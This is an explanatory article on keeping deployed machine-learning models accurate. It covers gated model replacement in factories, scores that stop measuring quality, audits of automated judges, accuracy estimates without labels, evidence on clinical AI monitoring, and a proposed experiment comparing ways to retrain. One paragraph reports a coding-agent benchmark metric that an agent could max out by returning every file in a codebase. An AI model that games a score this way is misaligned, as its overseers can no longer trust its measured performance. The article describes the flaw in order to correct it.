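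*Autonomous Model Lifecycle Management for Digital Twin-Based Manufacturing Control* (Gu, Cook and colleagues, 2026) describes a test for replacing models that car-parts factories have used since 2023. The system manages more than 200 pairs of models. In each pair, one model predicts how a machine will respond and the other chooses the machine's settings. The system retrains the models for each product about three times a quarter. The best of several candidates must beat the current model and meet fixed standards before it can replace it. About 78% of retrained models pass. A conventional controller runs alongside the models and takes over when no approved model is available.

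The failure rate of more than one in five suggests that automatically installing every retrained model would be a mistake. But the figures come from the company that makes the system, and Gu and colleagues did not compare factories with and without the test. Factory sensors also measure results continuously, so these models do not depend on labels from flagged cases. Operators did not always accept models that passed the test. When one factory switched off a penalty for unusual settings, operators overrode about 23% of the models that had met every accuracy standard. This percentage is rough because only 15 models were involved.

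### Scores that stop measuring quality

If engineers use a score to choose between versions of a model, they may improve the score without improving the model. For example, if the company treats fewer flagged cases as a sign of success, engineers might prefer versions that are more confident but no more accurate. Flagged cases could then fall from 2,160 to 1,000 a day while more errors pass the gate. NetTrustScore carries a similar risk because it can reward overconfidence.

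Jarmak describes a tool for testing coding agents. One of its scores measured the share of the relevant files that an agent found, so an agent could get a perfect score by returning every file in the codebase. Jarmak withdrew the score after a day and switched to one that also penalises irrelevant files.

A company can protect itself by keeping an audit sample that engineers never use for retraining or setting thresholds. But if they use the sample to choose between many versions of the model, the best result may be partly luck, as with KC-Agent's repeated attempts. The company then needs fresh cases to measure how well the chosen version performs.

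Teams also get a distorted picture if they review only the cases where a person and an automated checker disagree. Jarmak warns that such a review covers only problems the monitoring has already detected and misses mistakes the person and the checker share. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026), automated judges and a human grader disagreed on 121 of 1,000 proofs. A stronger model regraded 40 of these without seeing the earlier grades. Its grades matched the human's on 22 and the judges' on 18, so neither was clearly the better reference. The regrading also could not reveal errors among the 879 proofs on which the human and the judges had agreed. If both were wrong on 5% of those, there would be about 44 more errors.

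The automated judges in *CulturalRiddles* shared about two-thirds of their errors. Their disagreements were still useful because they tended to occur on answers that people also found hard to score. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes a better way to compare two automated judges. Within a chosen set, a person reviewed every case where at least one judge disagreed with the existing label, plus a sample of cases where both agreed with it. The sample can reveal cases where both judges and the label are wrong.

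### Estimating accuracy without labels

Because audits are expensive, engineers would like to estimate accuracy from unlabelled cases. The simplest method adds up the model's own doubts:

expected errors = sum of (1 − confidence) over all accepted cases.

If the 7,840 accepted cases have an average confidence of 0.99, the method predicts 78 errors, about half the true number. It works only if the model is well calibrated on those cases, and it undercounts when the model makes many confident errors.

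Another approach is to train a second model to fill in the missing labels. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) does this to compare how a decision rule treats different groups when only accepted people have labels, and analyses how the second model's errors distort the comparison. A second model trained only on flagged cases would have to extrapolate to unflagged ones, which may be quite different.

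Engineers can also reweight the labelled cases to resemble the unlabelled ones. This requires every kind of case to have some chance of being labelled, but a fixed threshold gives accepted cases no chance. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) covers the harder situation in which the population changes and the labels come from a biased subset. It warns that a shift that looks harmless among labelled cases can hide a large loss of accuracy in groups whose labels are missing.

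A small audit can correct these estimates. Farahat uses prediction-powered inference, which takes an automated estimate for all cases and adds the average difference between people's labels and the automated ones in the audit. Suppose a checker predicts that 1.5% of the 7,840 accepted cases are wrong. Among the 500 audited cases, it predicts seven errors and people find ten, a difference of three, or 0.6% of the sample. The corrected estimate is 1.5% + 0.6% = 2.1%, or about 165 errors. This estimate is more precise than one from the audit alone if the checker usually agrees with people. The correction removes the checker's bias even when the checker is poor, provided that the audit is random and the annotators are right.

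### Evidence from live systems

The evidence on deployed systems is limited and comes mostly from medicine. Andersen, Birk-Korch and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care*, described the evidence on specific monitoring methods as sparse and varied. El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, examined 25 reviews and also found little mature evidence from systems in routine use. The reviews consistently recommended monitoring after deployment, but there was little agreement on what result should trigger action.

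Only a few of the 18 studies in *Clinical AI Beyond Development* examined live systems, mostly in radiology and in rich countries. Some findings support the concerns above. In one study, patient data changed in clinically important ways without an obvious fall in average performance. In another, calibration got worse while the model still ranked patients about as well as before, which could make a fixed threshold unsafe. Schinkel and colleagues (2023), however, tracked a model in real time without showing its outputs to doctors and found that its performance stayed stable.

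The review also describes organisations that look for errors their systems missed. Thomas and colleagues (2023) reported on a system with a second reading by consultants, a search for patients who returned with the same problem, and an investigation into the causes of errors. This resembles an audit of accepted cases. El Arab and colleagues found that monitoring was more useful when staff had a set procedure for acting on the results, but the evidence does not show how much such feedback improves a model over time.

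Other hospitals may do much less. In *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight*, Yesil (2026) summarises a review of 12 clinical AI studies. Nearly all the projects involved doctors during development, but none reported a formal system for clinicians to keep overseeing the AI after launch. Yesil concludes that monitoring after launch was "entirely absent". This conclusion is too strong, because a hospital may monitor a system without describing the monitoring in a paper, and Thomas and colleagues show that some hospitals do monitor. *From Algorithm to Bedside* also states that most deployed clinical AI tools are never systematically re-evaluated, but gives no measurement to support this.

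Evidence is scarce even before a model is retrained. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Lunde (2026) searched for trials of every AI device the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared up to December 2025. Only 34 of the 1,357 devices were linked to registered prospective trials, and only three had been tested on outcomes such as deaths or readmissions.

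### Comparing ways to retrain

To test whether feedback helps, researchers could run four copies of one model on the same cases for several months. The copies would run silently alongside the existing process so that their outputs could not change the outcomes. Each copy would have its own gate, and all four would refer the same number of cases.

1. The first copy never changes.
2. The second retrains on labels from its own flagged cases.
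3. The third retrains on the same number of labels, but a fifth of them come from randomly chosen accepted cases.
4. The fourth retrains like the second, but a new version must pass a replacement test on random cases before it takes over.

Annotators would also label a separate random sample without seeing any copy's answers, and the researchers would not use those labels for training or replacement tests. About 4,000 accepted cases per copy would usually be enough to distinguish an error rate of 2% from one of 3%, and many of the same cases could be used for all four copies. The researchers would count errors separately for flagged and accepted cases, and would also count the answers that were right before each retraining and wrong after it. They would continue through at least one real change in the data, such as the warehouse's first delivery of furniture.

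If the second copy ended with fewer errors than the first and about as few as the third, labels from flagged cases would be enough to keep a model accurate. If the second copy's errors fell among flagged cases but rose among accepted ones, the feedback would be misleading the company. Comparing the third and fourth copies would then show whether it is better to use random labels to train the model or to test its replacements.
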